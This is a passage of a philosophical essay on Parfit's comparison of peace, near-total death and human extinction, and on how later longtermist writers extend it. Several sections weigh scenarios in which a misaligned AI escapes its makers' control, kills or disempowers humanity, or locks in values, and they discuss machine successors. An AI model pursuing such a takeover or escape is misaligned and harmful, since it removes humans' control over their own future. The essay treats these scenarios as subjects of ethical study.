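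The AI does not have to be misaligned on either route. An obedient system serving an immortal dictator would lock in the dictator's values, much as in Bostrom's 2002 case of a small group controlling the first superintelligence. MacAskill's concern is therefore broader than misaligned AI, and solving Bostrom's control problem might make some forms of lock-in easier.

Mogensen replied in the debate that he guessed extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought much about it. Another participant, Tyler John, described efforts to change the long-term future as power grabs by people with a particular set of values, a description he called cynical and oversimplified. His description applies to attempts to lock in good values, but hardly to attempts to stop anyone from locking in their own.

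### Why a takeover is unlike a war

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no civilisation to continue human history, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of its own. This changes the arithmetic behind Parfit's ranking. Suppose again that the population is 8 billion, and that the survivors of a disaster that kills 99% of people would certainly recover. If machines would create a future as valuable as ours after human extinction, the only additional loss from killing the last 1% is 80 million deaths, compared with 7.92 billion in the first 99%. The step from peace to 99% is then 99 times as great as the step from 99% to 100%, the same ratio as when only deaths are counted.

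The reversal holds only if we are almost certain that the machines' future would be good. Suppose that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, Bostrom's figure for future lives on Earth, and that there is a 99% chance that the machines would fully replace their value. The remaining 1% chance is an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, more than 12,000 times the number of deaths if 99% of people alive today were killed. So on the total view, Parfit's ranking holds even if we are fairly optimistic about machines.

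A more serious difficulty is that survivors may be less likely to recover from a misaligned AI than from a nuclear war. Once a nuclear war is over, nothing actively stops the survivors from rebuilding. A misaligned AI that had killed 99% of people would still be there. If Bostrom is right that it would prevent us from replacing it, the remaining 80 million would have little prospect of rebuilding unless it broke down, lost interest in them or left. The death of 99% would then be nearly as bad as extinction, as it would be after any war from which recovery was unlikely.

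A war would destroy humanity's future by killing people, whereas an AI could take control of that future without killing anyone. Parfit's ranking doesn't cover this case, because his three outcomes differ only in how many people die. His reasons may still apply. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible because it prevents centuries of science, art and moral progress should also object to an AI that keeps people alive and healthy but prevents all three.

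### One takeover with four endings

The table covers four possible outcomes if an AI system escapes its makers' control. Bostrom's column uses the classes he defined in 2013.

| Ending | Parfit's comparison | Bostrom | Ord | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and nothing of value follows | The same loss as a war that kills everyone | Existential catastrophe: extinction, or a flawed future if the machines count as intelligent life | Existential catastrophe | Nearly all value lost, but not the end of intelligent life if the machines count |
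| AI kills everyone and conscious, flourishing machines follow | Not covered | Possibly no existential catastrophe | Possibly none, if the machines are moral agents and count as our successors | Civilisation continues, and its value depends on how the machines live |
| Humans survive but never regain control | Not covered, since nobody dies | Existential catastrophe if only a small part of the possible value remains | Existential catastrophe, unless we are lucky | Value lock-in, as bad as the values that win |
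| 99% of people die and the rest recover | The 99% war, with recovery assumed | Not existential | Not existential | Survival, perhaps with worse values afterwards |

The definitions differ only on the two endings in which something other than a free human civilisation continues. They match on the ending in which nothing of value follows and the one in which people recover, which are also the endings closest to Parfit's two wars.

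How bad the endings are is a separate question from what to call them. We can assume that 10¹⁶ human lives would otherwise follow, that the flourishing machines' future is worth as much as those lives, and that life under the AI's control is worth half as much as it could have been.

| Ending | Deaths | Loss on the total view, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value follows | 8 billion | about 10¹⁶ |
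| Flourishing machines follow | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Humans never regain control | None | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 99% die and the rest recover | 7.92 billion | 7.92 billion |

On the total view, the ending in which nobody dies is about 600,000 times worse than the one in which machines murder everyone and then flourish. Someone who cares only about people now alive would reverse that judgement, and would see no difference between the two endings in which everyone dies. Few people will be comfortable with either judgement. The total view implies the first because it treats lives as replaceable. This was less noticeable in Parfit's example because a nuclear war leaves nobody to replace the dead.

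### Could machines make up for human extinction?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, both suggested that it could be desirable for machines to replace humanity if certain conditions were met. In 2024, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça made a more cautious proposal, that artificial successors could be a fallback if runaway climate change or a deadly pandemic were going to destroy humanity anyway. This is much easier to accept than a takeover, because the machines would replace people who were already about to die out and wouldn't have to kill anyone.

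The argument for successors rests on what we value about ourselves. Steve Fuller, a sociologist writing for IEET in 2015, points out that Linnaeus named *Homo sapiens* for its mind rather than its body, and asks whether such a mind might do better outside an "upright ape". Bostrom's broad use of "humanity" relies on the same idea. Humans have driven many species extinct without causing an existential catastrophe by his definition. If species membership doesn't matter in itself, the extinction of our species need not be an existential catastrophe either.

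Sidgwick's example of universal childlessness tests this well because it separates replacement from murder. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no children, and conscious machines carry on with science, art and good lives of their own. A utilitarian who agreed with Sidgwick that universal childlessness would be a crime should see no crime here, so long as the machines are happy enough. Parfit's second group should also be satisfied if the machines' achievements are as high as ours would have been. Someone who still thinks a great loss has occurred must care about something besides happiness and achievement, such as human beings themselves. Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake could explain this reaction, if he wants to preserve humans in particular and not just any creature with similar capacities.

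In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) argues that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about which futures would be best. Two people might both sign a statement that we should prevent human extinction, even though one hopes that posthuman machines will replace *Homo sapiens* and the other wants to prevent that. Torres also distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. In an AI takeover, going extinct would involve the killing, which nearly everyone condemns, while being extinct would be the later absence of human beings. Successor machines could make up only for the absence, because however well they lived, they would do nothing for the eight billion people who died.

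Even people who would accept conscious successors may doubt that a takeover would produce any. In the debate that Tremlett organised, David Manheim thought an AI that destroyed us would most likely not be sentient, since we have little control over AI systems and don't know how to create sentience. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, thought AI successors would probably not matter morally.

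Octopuses provide an argument on the other side. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm, so if octopuses are conscious, either consciousness has evolved more than once or that worm already had it. Either possibility suggests that consciousness is not very hard to produce. But octopuses and people are both animals with nervous systems, so the argument only weakly supports the idea that a computer could be conscious.

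Parfit's two groups would also judge an unconscious successor differently. A utilitarian would see no value in a galaxy of unconscious machines. The verdict is less clear for someone who values the ideal goods. In Sidgwick's sense, these goods seem to require somebody who knows and contemplates, but Parfit meant the achievements of a civilisation. Someone who valued the sciences as achievements would have to decide whether physics completed by an unconscious machine counted as one.

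Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² possible lives on computers makes the question of consciousness more pressing. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that a hostile AI would create that many good lives, the expected value of its takeover would be 10⁴⁶ lives. On the total view, that is vastly better than a billion peaceful years of humanity on Earth, which would contain 10¹⁶ lives. A utilitarian can avoid recommending the takeover by comparing it with a future in which people keep control and also settle the universe, because the takeover would then lose nearly all of the expected value. But this defence of humanity oddly depends on our leaving Earth.

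Fuller considers "adaptive preference formation", psychologists' term for people's tendency to come to want whatever they are likely to get, a subtler and greater danger than annihilation. Ord mentions the risk that people will slowly hand over more and more power to AI systems. People who lived through this might gradually come to see machine successors as an improvement, and their approval would then be poor evidence that the machines were worth having.

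### When AI counts as a survivor

The question in the 2025 debate referred to "our" extinction, and Tremlett defined "our" as meaning intelligent life from Earth. Under that definition, a world in which AI had killed every human could count as one in which we survived. Tremlett later explained that he hadn't meant to include worlds inhabited only by unconscious machines.

Participants gave very different estimates of the risk this century, partly because they were estimating different things.

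| Participant | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| finm (a username) | Much less than 1% | The end of all intelligent life from Earth, with surviving AI counting as life |
| MacAskill | 1% to 5%, tentatively | A point of no return, after which humans and most other mammals are gone and no technological species ever evolves again |
| Colbourn | About 90% | Misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere, if there is no well-enforced worldwide moratorium |

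MacAskill's low figure is compatible with a high risk of an AI takeover, because a takeover would leave an intelligent civilisation of some kind in existence. Colbourn's figure is higher partly because he doesn't think such a civilisation would matter morally. But they may also disagree about the facts, since anyone who reaches 90% must think that superintelligence will probably be built this century and will probably be lethal.

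If AI counts as a survivor, it becomes one of the less likely causes of extinction. Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the key danger, because it would kill people and leave no machines to succeed them. Most other life would survive, but he thinks a technological culture like ours is unlikely to evolve again. One commenter in *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* considers future war the main risk of literal extinction. The commenter thinks AI deserves the most attention, but that work on it is almost entirely about how good the future will be if "we" survive, even if all the humans die. On this view, Parfit's example of nuclear war suits his argument about extinction better than AI does.

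Mogensen's point about evolution also applies to Parfit's war. Parfit thought the Earth would remain habitable for a billion years, and other species would have that time too. If another animal were likely to develop a civilisation in that time, human extinction from any cause would destroy less of the future than he supposed.

MacAskill drew an unusual practical conclusion from this argument. He cited efforts to ensure that misaligned AI "produces a somewhat-better future" than it otherwise would, even if it kills us all, as an example of badly neglected work. This makes sense on the total view. It also takes the idea that the lost future matters more than the deaths about as far as anyone has, because the beneficiaries would be the machines that replaced us.

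### Judged by the interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when we should build superintelligence if only people now alive count. He is partly replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, most of which superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Ord had used for existential risk as a whole.

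"Everyone dies" means different things in the two sentences. Without superintelligence, the people now alive will die one by one, and their children and grandchildren will take their place. In the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, nobody takes their place. This difference is nearly all that matters to both of Parfit's groups, but it doesn't matter to someone who counts only existing people.

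Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

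which is true whenever x is below about 97%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. Launching is then better for people now alive, on average, if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after success | Quality of life afterwards | Highest risk at which launching still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | The same | 97% |
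| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years | The same | 33% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 67% |

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. It also assumes a now-or-never choice, which hardly anyone faces. Bostrom therefore asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer, and usually finds that the best delay is no more than a few years. The best delay is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, or when people give less weight to years in the distant future. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

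Bostrom's figures can be compared with those in his 2003 paper. Suppose that waiting would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%. If only people alive now count, and their life expectancy is 40 years before the launch and 1,400 after it, this gain is worth a delay of about five and a half months. On the total view, which also counts future people, the same gain from the same technology is worth a delay of about 11 million years if civilisation has a billion years ahead of it.

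The model also ignores humanity's long-term future, which Parfit's ranking depends on. In terms of average life expectancy, a 99% chance that everyone dies is just as bad as the certain death of 99% of people, if the survivors are chosen at random and live equally long either way. But if the remaining 1% would recover, humanity would keep its whole future in the second case and have a 99% chance of losing it in the first. Anyone persuaded by Parfit's passage will think the 99% chance of extinction is much worse.

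Bostrom had already said in 2003 that utilitarians who count only existing people must balance safety against speed. *Superintelligence* includes a section on the same point, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, explains that people now alive are at risk of dying within the century and that advanced technology might save them. Bostrom does not present his new results as final. In the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis from an impersonal point of view, aimed at reducing existential risk, but put it off to future work that "might never get done". He also says that anyone who wants to know which timeline would be best overall must consider other important factors.

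In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström takes Bostrom's paper to be mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Yet by Bostrom's simple model, he is one of the people with most to gain from a launch. If he could otherwise expect to live about 25 more years, a launch would raise his life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 98%.

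## Does the badness of extinction make small cuts in risk a priority?

Parfit ranked three outcomes without giving probabilities or advice. Whether preventing extinction should come ahead of other good causes also depends on how much our efforts would change its probability and what else those efforts could achieve. Extinction caused by a collapse of the vacuum of space would be as bad as any other extinction, but preventing it isn't a priority because nobody can make it less likely.

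### The argument in symbols

Let L be the value lost if humanity dies out this century, d the amount by which some project lowers the probability of that, and B the good that the same money and work would do elsewhere. The project has the greater expected value if

d × L > B.

Parfit's passage is only about L, the size of the loss from extinction. If L is large enough, d, the cut in the risk of extinction, can be tiny and still be a priority. This is how Bostrom could value a cut of a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives. If L is 10¹⁶ lives and the alternative is to save a thousand people for certain, a cut of more than one in ten trillion saves more lives in expectation.

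Getting from this inequality to a priority takes three premises that Parfit's ranking doesn't need:

- **Lasting effect:** surviving this century gives humanity a good chance of the whole long future, and not just a reprieve until the next disaster.
- **Proportional weight:** a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion lives is worth as much as saving one life for certain.
- **No prior claim:** no other duty, such as helping people who are in need now, takes precedence.

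Even then, the conclusion may be narrow. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case covers only a few risks and choices, and concerns the value of doing a little more than the world does now. It doesn't follow that we should base every decision on the far future, or that the same effort would be worth as much after a large increase in spending.

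### Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) disputes the premise about lasting effect, but not the total view or the use of expected value. He starts from a model of Ord's in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If we survive this century, the expected value of all later centuries is v × (1 − r) ÷ r. That is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20%, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

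Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves later risks alone. It then prevents extinction with probability f × r. If it does, humanity gains this century and the expected value of the later ones, which together come to v ÷ r. The project is therefore worth

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out, because doubling the risk makes the project twice as likely to save us but makes the future it saves half as long. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%.

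If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, a cut of the same size is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2%, but a two-hundredth of a century when the risk is 20%.

The same thing happens to proportional cuts if later centuries are better than this one, as they might be if populations grow. Suppose the centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on. A cut by a fraction f is then worth f × v ÷ r. At a risk of 20%, the most anyone could gain is 5v, and cutting the risk by a hundredth of itself gains 0.05v. Thorstad also works out steeper growth, such as cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation that settles space at a steady speed in every direction.

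| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Growing in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Growing with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Growing with the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

*Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of itself, in units of the present century's value.*

The last row shows how much the result depends on population growth, since 60 centuries is a large gain from a modest cut in risk. Thorstad urges caution about assuming this growth because demographers expect the population to shrink, and because growth would have to begin soon to make much difference.

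A project that lowered the risk in every future century would do better, but a small cut would still add little. If each century has the same value and a 20% risk of extinction, cutting the risk by a tenth in all centuries is worth only five ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

These results are a problem for anyone who values a small cut in risk by multiplying it by Parfit's billion years, or ten million centuries. If each century carried a risk of only one in a million, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving them all. For an even chance, the risk would have to be about one in 14 million per century. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad thinks leading models leave out such considerations and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

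But a century is worth a great deal. If ten billion people live in each one, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth of its current level is worth 100 million lives, even in the simplest model, while cutting it by a trillionth is worth a hundredth of a life. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against projects that would reduce the risk only minutely, and much weaker against any that could reduce it noticeably at a reasonable price. He says himself that reducing existential risk could turn out to be quite valuable.

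### A dangerous period followed by safety

People who think the risk is high now usually expect it to fall. Thorstad, following Sagan, uses the term *time of perils* hypothesis for the view that the risk will fall to a very low level if we get through the next few centuries. Ord's idea of the Precipice is one version of this hypothesis.

Let the dangerous period last N centuries with risk r in each, and let s be the risk per century afterwards. The safe future is worth v × (1 − s) ÷ s to those who reach it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

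f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v × (1 − s) ÷ s.

The first term can never exceed the value of one century. Nearly all the value has to come from the second term, which is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
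| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

*Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth of itself, in centuries, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.*

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula show that this figure belongs to 0.01%.)

Thorstad explains why it matters so much how long the risk lasts by comparing two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if they survive. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens on any one day, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

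The EA Forum's *Time of perils* reports an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect us from natural disasters. Thorstad considers several reasons for expecting this fall and finds them too weak.

One reason the risk might fall is that humanity will become wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that a country with a twentieth of the world's people already has a twentieth of the world's reasons to prevent extinction, so even a perfectly united world would care at most twenty times as much as that country does now. The risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

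A better argument comes from economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, as it does with carbon emissions, whereas the people who think risk is high mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, and Thorstad sees little sign that it does.

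Settling other planets would not help soon enough either. It would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural dangers make up very little of Ord's estimate of the total risk. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to defeat a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage every other risk. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), limits its conclusion to arguments that don't appeal to AI. This is a large gap, because many of the people he is answering expect AI to transform the world this century. The argument is awkward for them too, since MacAskill fears that a single body with permanent control could lock in bad values.

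A better reply from Thorstad's critics is that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and gives a 1% chance to it falling to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, and 1.6 of them come from the 1% chance. If the later risk were one in a million, the same 1% chance would contribute 160 centuries. To keep the hypothesis from dominating the calculation, Thorstad would have to show that it is extremely unlikely, and objections to the arguments for it can't show that.

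*Extinction risk and longtermism* (undated) quotes Beckstead's view that we would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to last a billion years, and concludes that longtermists can make their case without appealing to tiny probabilities. But this uncertainty supports the astronomical figures only if there is a real chance that the risk is high now and will be low later. If the risk is the same in every century and we merely don't know what it is, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is still worth f × v, because if the future is long, there is hardly any risk this century to remove.

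The argument therefore depends on what is causing the present danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk this century, so doubts about that risk may make work on poverty, health or climate change relatively more attractive. This is compatible with Thorstad's view that low risk makes survival more valuable. If AI is less dangerous than people fear, each percentage point of risk we remove is worth more, but work on AI has fewer points to remove.

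### Tiny chances of vast value

Even if the future is long in expectation, one person or charity can usually change the probability of extinction only slightly. Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however small, is better than a certain benefit. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives an example that makes this view hard to accept. We could guarantee hundreds of millions of years of justice and happiness for all life on Earth, or take a gamble with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better and otherwise die at once. If we should maximize expected value and there is no limit to how good a future can be, then we should take the gamble when the better outcome is good enough.

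Tarsney argues that the obvious response, ignoring very small probabilities, doesn't apply to most efforts to prevent extinction. When someone reduces the risk from 20% to 19.999999%, survival and extinction are both quite likely with or without the effort, so a rule that ignores unlikely outcomes would ignore neither. The same is true of voting, where one vote slightly raises a candidate's already fair chance of winning.

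Avoiding the conclusion would require ignoring small *differences* in probability, which leads to circular preferences. A simplified version of Tarsney's argument uses a fair die with a thousand faces, numbered from 1 to 1,000, that determines how good the future will be. You can raise every number by one, except that the highest drops to 1. This gives you a 99.9% chance of a small gain and a 0.1% chance of a great loss. If you never let a difference of one in a thousand outweigh a nearly certain gain, you will accept this offer, and accept it again on the new die. After a thousand offers you have the original die back, having preferred each die to the one before. The same argument works against a lower threshold if the die has more faces.

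Wilkinson (2020) adds in *In defense of fanaticism* that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect. This can happen if extra value counts for less when the world already contains a lot of it. How much good a project would do then depends, for example, on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd.

Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks we can keep the common-sense view. He compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works well at ordinary speeds and fails at extreme ones. He says some arguments for fanaticism defeat crude versions of moderation but not the more plausible ones, and the remaining difficulties affect fanatics as well. This is a reasonable defence of refusing the one in 10¹⁰⁰ gamble. But it doesn't establish where ordinary conditions end, and a cut in risk of one in a hundred million could fall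 on either side.

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*. They answer that rejecting fanaticism may be worse than accepting it, and that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough to raise the problem. The second answer is stronger for a government that could reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point than for an individual donor.

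The most ambitious recent reply is Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026). He thinks people can rationally take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that in real circumstances almost any sensible attitude will often lead to the same choices as maximizing expected value. He relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

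Taken alone, a small chance of a huge benefit never dominates a certain benefit. But nobody knows how much value the rest of the world contains, including the lives of all past people and animals, and our uncertainty about it spans at least billions of lives. Suppose we are so uncertain that no particular total has more than about a one in ten billion chance of being right. Saving one life for certain then raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most one in ten billion. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a vast future can raise that chance by more, whatever the total, so long as very high and very low totals aren't too improbable. Even a cautious person should then prefer the project to saving one life for certain.

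This argument is ingenious, but it applies only to people who judge the world by adding up the value of every life in it, including past lives, and Parfit's second group didn't do that. As Tarsney intends, it also stops applying when the probabilities are small enough. For example, you might now be carrying an unknown germ that could kill everyone, so strict expected-value reasoning could require you to wear protective clothing to work for the rest of your life, but Tarsney's view allows you to refuse.

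### Duties to people now alive

Showing that an action would do the most good doesn't show that we must do it. Most people think they are sometimes allowed to favour their own projects, and that they owe more to some people than to others. In *The moral case for long-term thinking*, MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue that we are nevertheless required to work for the long-term future, because the benefits are large and we would give up comparatively little.

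This rests on the principle that when the stakes are very high, nothing seriously forbids the action and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* (undated) calls the principle extremely modest, since even many philosophers who believe in strict-sounding moral rules allow exceptions when enough is at stake.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that we have strong grounds for rejecting a principle of this kind. He also uses Parfit's Non-Identity Problem to question the step from what would be best to what we ought to do. The stakes are high in that one world is much better than another, but it isn't clear that stakes of this kind can override what we owe to particular people. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* answers that we can care about future people as individuals, and that we can have decisive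 reason to do what is best even if nobody calls it a duty. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from what morality demands to what a good person would choose.

A related objection is that many small claims may not add up to outweigh a large one. Suppose the same money could save one child from a fatal disease or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk saves 80 of them in expectation, even before we count future generations. But it improves each person's chance of living by only one in a hundred million, while the child would otherwise die. Some philosophers hold that we should compare people's claims one by one, or add up only claims that are strong enough to compete with the strongest. Heikkinen shows that such views conflict with strong longtermism, and advises longtermists to argue against them instead of trying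 to accommodate them. The best argument against them is probably that they also imply we should rescue one trapped miner even when spending the same money on safety equipment would save 80 others, if the equipment reduced each miner's risk by a small enough amount.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, asks what rights people in the distant future have now. He calls those who are sufficiently likely to exist "expected persons" and thinks we can wrong them today even if our actions end up not harming them. But he holds that their present moral status is lower than ours, because being likely to become a person matters only because being a person does. In his view, a present interest should therefore take priority over an equally weighty future one. Feeding people who are starving now would come before preventing an equally serious harm from climate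 change in two thousand years, but preventing that harm would still come before giving people today trivial benefits. Floris concludes that this rules out the view that the far future matters most, but not the view that it is one of our main moral priorities.

Floris's ranking alone would not stop the number of future people from deciding the matter. If each future person's claim counted for a thousandth as much as a living person's, the claims of 10¹⁶ future people would still outweigh those of the eight billion alive now by more than a thousand to one. Floris therefore also needs some limit on adding up claims. Like MacAskill's example of broken glass, Floris's account fits climate change better than extinction.

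If Thorstad is right, a high risk of extinction gives utilitarians less reason to neglect present poverty for the sake of later generations, because those generations will probably never exist. He adds that some efforts to prevent extinction may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. For example, an $80 billion project that reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million living people in expectation, at $10,000 per life. This argument avoids most of the objections about future people and tiny probabilities, but it does not use Parfit's ranking.

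## Did Parfit later say what his successors say?

Parfit returned to humanity's future several times in the three decades after *Reasons and Persons*, though seldom for more than a page or two. He moved closer to the views of Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill on some points, especially how much survival matters and the value of extra happy lives, but he wrote almost nothing on other points.

### A critical period

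About a hundred pages before the three outcomes, Parfit had written that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". MacAskill quotes this as the forerunner of a better-known remark in the second volume of Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history" (page 616). Parfit wrote there that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever, and would soon let us transform ourselves and our successors. He thought that if we act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period, and our descendants could then spread through the galaxy if they needed to. On page 620 he wrote: "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

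In the 1984 passage, Parfit ranks outcomes without recommending any action, so this is an addition. But he used the superlative loosely. He also gave a different answer in 2011 when he wrote that what matters is that rich people give up some luxuries, stop overheating the atmosphere and keep the planet fit for intelligent life. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* reproduces that answer.

Parfit also gave a new reason for caring about survival. He thought that if we are alone in the universe, humanity and its successors may decide "whether it will all be worth it", meaning whether the universe's existence will have been good on the whole. He was inclined to think that the past had been worth it, judged by happiness and suffering alone. In the 1984 passage he never claimed that the future would be good, but here he at least hopes so. In the third volume he adds that we will increasingly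 have the power to make life good. Crisp could reply that the same power can make life terrible, and Parfit gives no argument about which use will prevail.

At the Oxford Union in June 2015, Parfit went further. He said it seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, he said, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, and "we could blow it, we could end it". He also gave the only argument MacAskill has found for the claim that this period is critical. A really large asteroid could end human history, so people need to start living elsewhere in space, and the danger will be smaller once they have spread out. He said that nuclear war, on which he had based his 1984 comparison, was probably not one of the ways our history might end soon.

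Settling space would protect humanity well from asteroids but, as Thorstad argues, poorly from the man-made dangers that make up most of Ord's estimate of existential risk.

MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is probably false, at least as he defines it. He measures a period's influence by how much good people can expect to do by spending a given sum directly at that time. If ours isn't the most influential period, people who want to improve the distant future should generally invest their money. At a real return of 5% a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in two centuries, a delay that matters very little if civilisation lasts for billions of years. MacAskill grants that Parfit may have meant something quite different, and Parfit probably did. He called the present critical because we could end human history now. That could be true even if nobody knew how to spend money on preventing extinction,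 and invested money would be useless if extinction came first.

### Survival and poverty

The third volume of Parfit's *On What Matters* (2017) came out three weeks after his death. In its closing pages (436–437), Parfit first says that rich people could easily prevent much of the suffering and many of the early deaths of the world's poorest, and that those who see nothing wrong in failing to do so are like people who thought they were justified in having slaves. He thinks the rich ought to transfer at least ten per cent of what they inherit or earn. He then says that what matters most now is "how we respond to various risks to the survival of humanity".

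Parfit doesn't explain how the two claims fit together. In the Oxford Union talk, he had called the suffering and early deaths of the poorest the greatest moral problem rich people are likely to face. Perhaps he meant that survival matters most for humanity as a whole, while neglect of the poor is the worst wrong a rich individual is likely to commit. The claims would then be consistent, but a donor still wouldn't know how to divide the ten per cent.

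The question came up in Parfit's dealings with Ord and MacAskill, who founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give a tenth of their income. According to the University of Oxford's *The Man from All Souls*, an article on a biography of Parfit, he supported the effective altruism movement but criticised parts of it. He signed the charity's pledge in 2014, after long discussion of its wording. He disliked the word "giving" because it suggested that the rich were entitled to their wealth, an objection he repeats on page 436. He also objected that the pledge covered only poverty. He argued that donors should be able to direct at least some of the money towards dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and he supported this with his comparison of peace, near-total death and extinction. The charity later widened the pledge.

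This is the closest Parfit came to using the comparison to give advice about money. He asked for an option, which is a much weaker request than Bostrom's "priority number one, two, three and four".

In 2016 Parfit agreed to advise the movement, and he read most of the closing pages of the third volume aloud at one of its conferences in Oxford. He remarked that some of this didn't need saying to that audience, and left out the figure of ten per cent. Less is recorded about his contact with Bostrom. Bostrom thanked him for comments or discussion in 2013 and 2014, and Parfit used Bostrom's term "existential risks" in his last paper without defining it.

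Parfit submitted *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), unfinished, the day before he died, and McMahan edited it for publication. In it, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that makes them unable to have children, so that history ends with them. He thinks this would probably be "very much worse" than survival, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years, here and elsewhere in the galaxy (page 119). He also says that it would be wrong to "increase or ignore existential risks" (page 131), whereas in 1984 he had said only that extinction would be bad.

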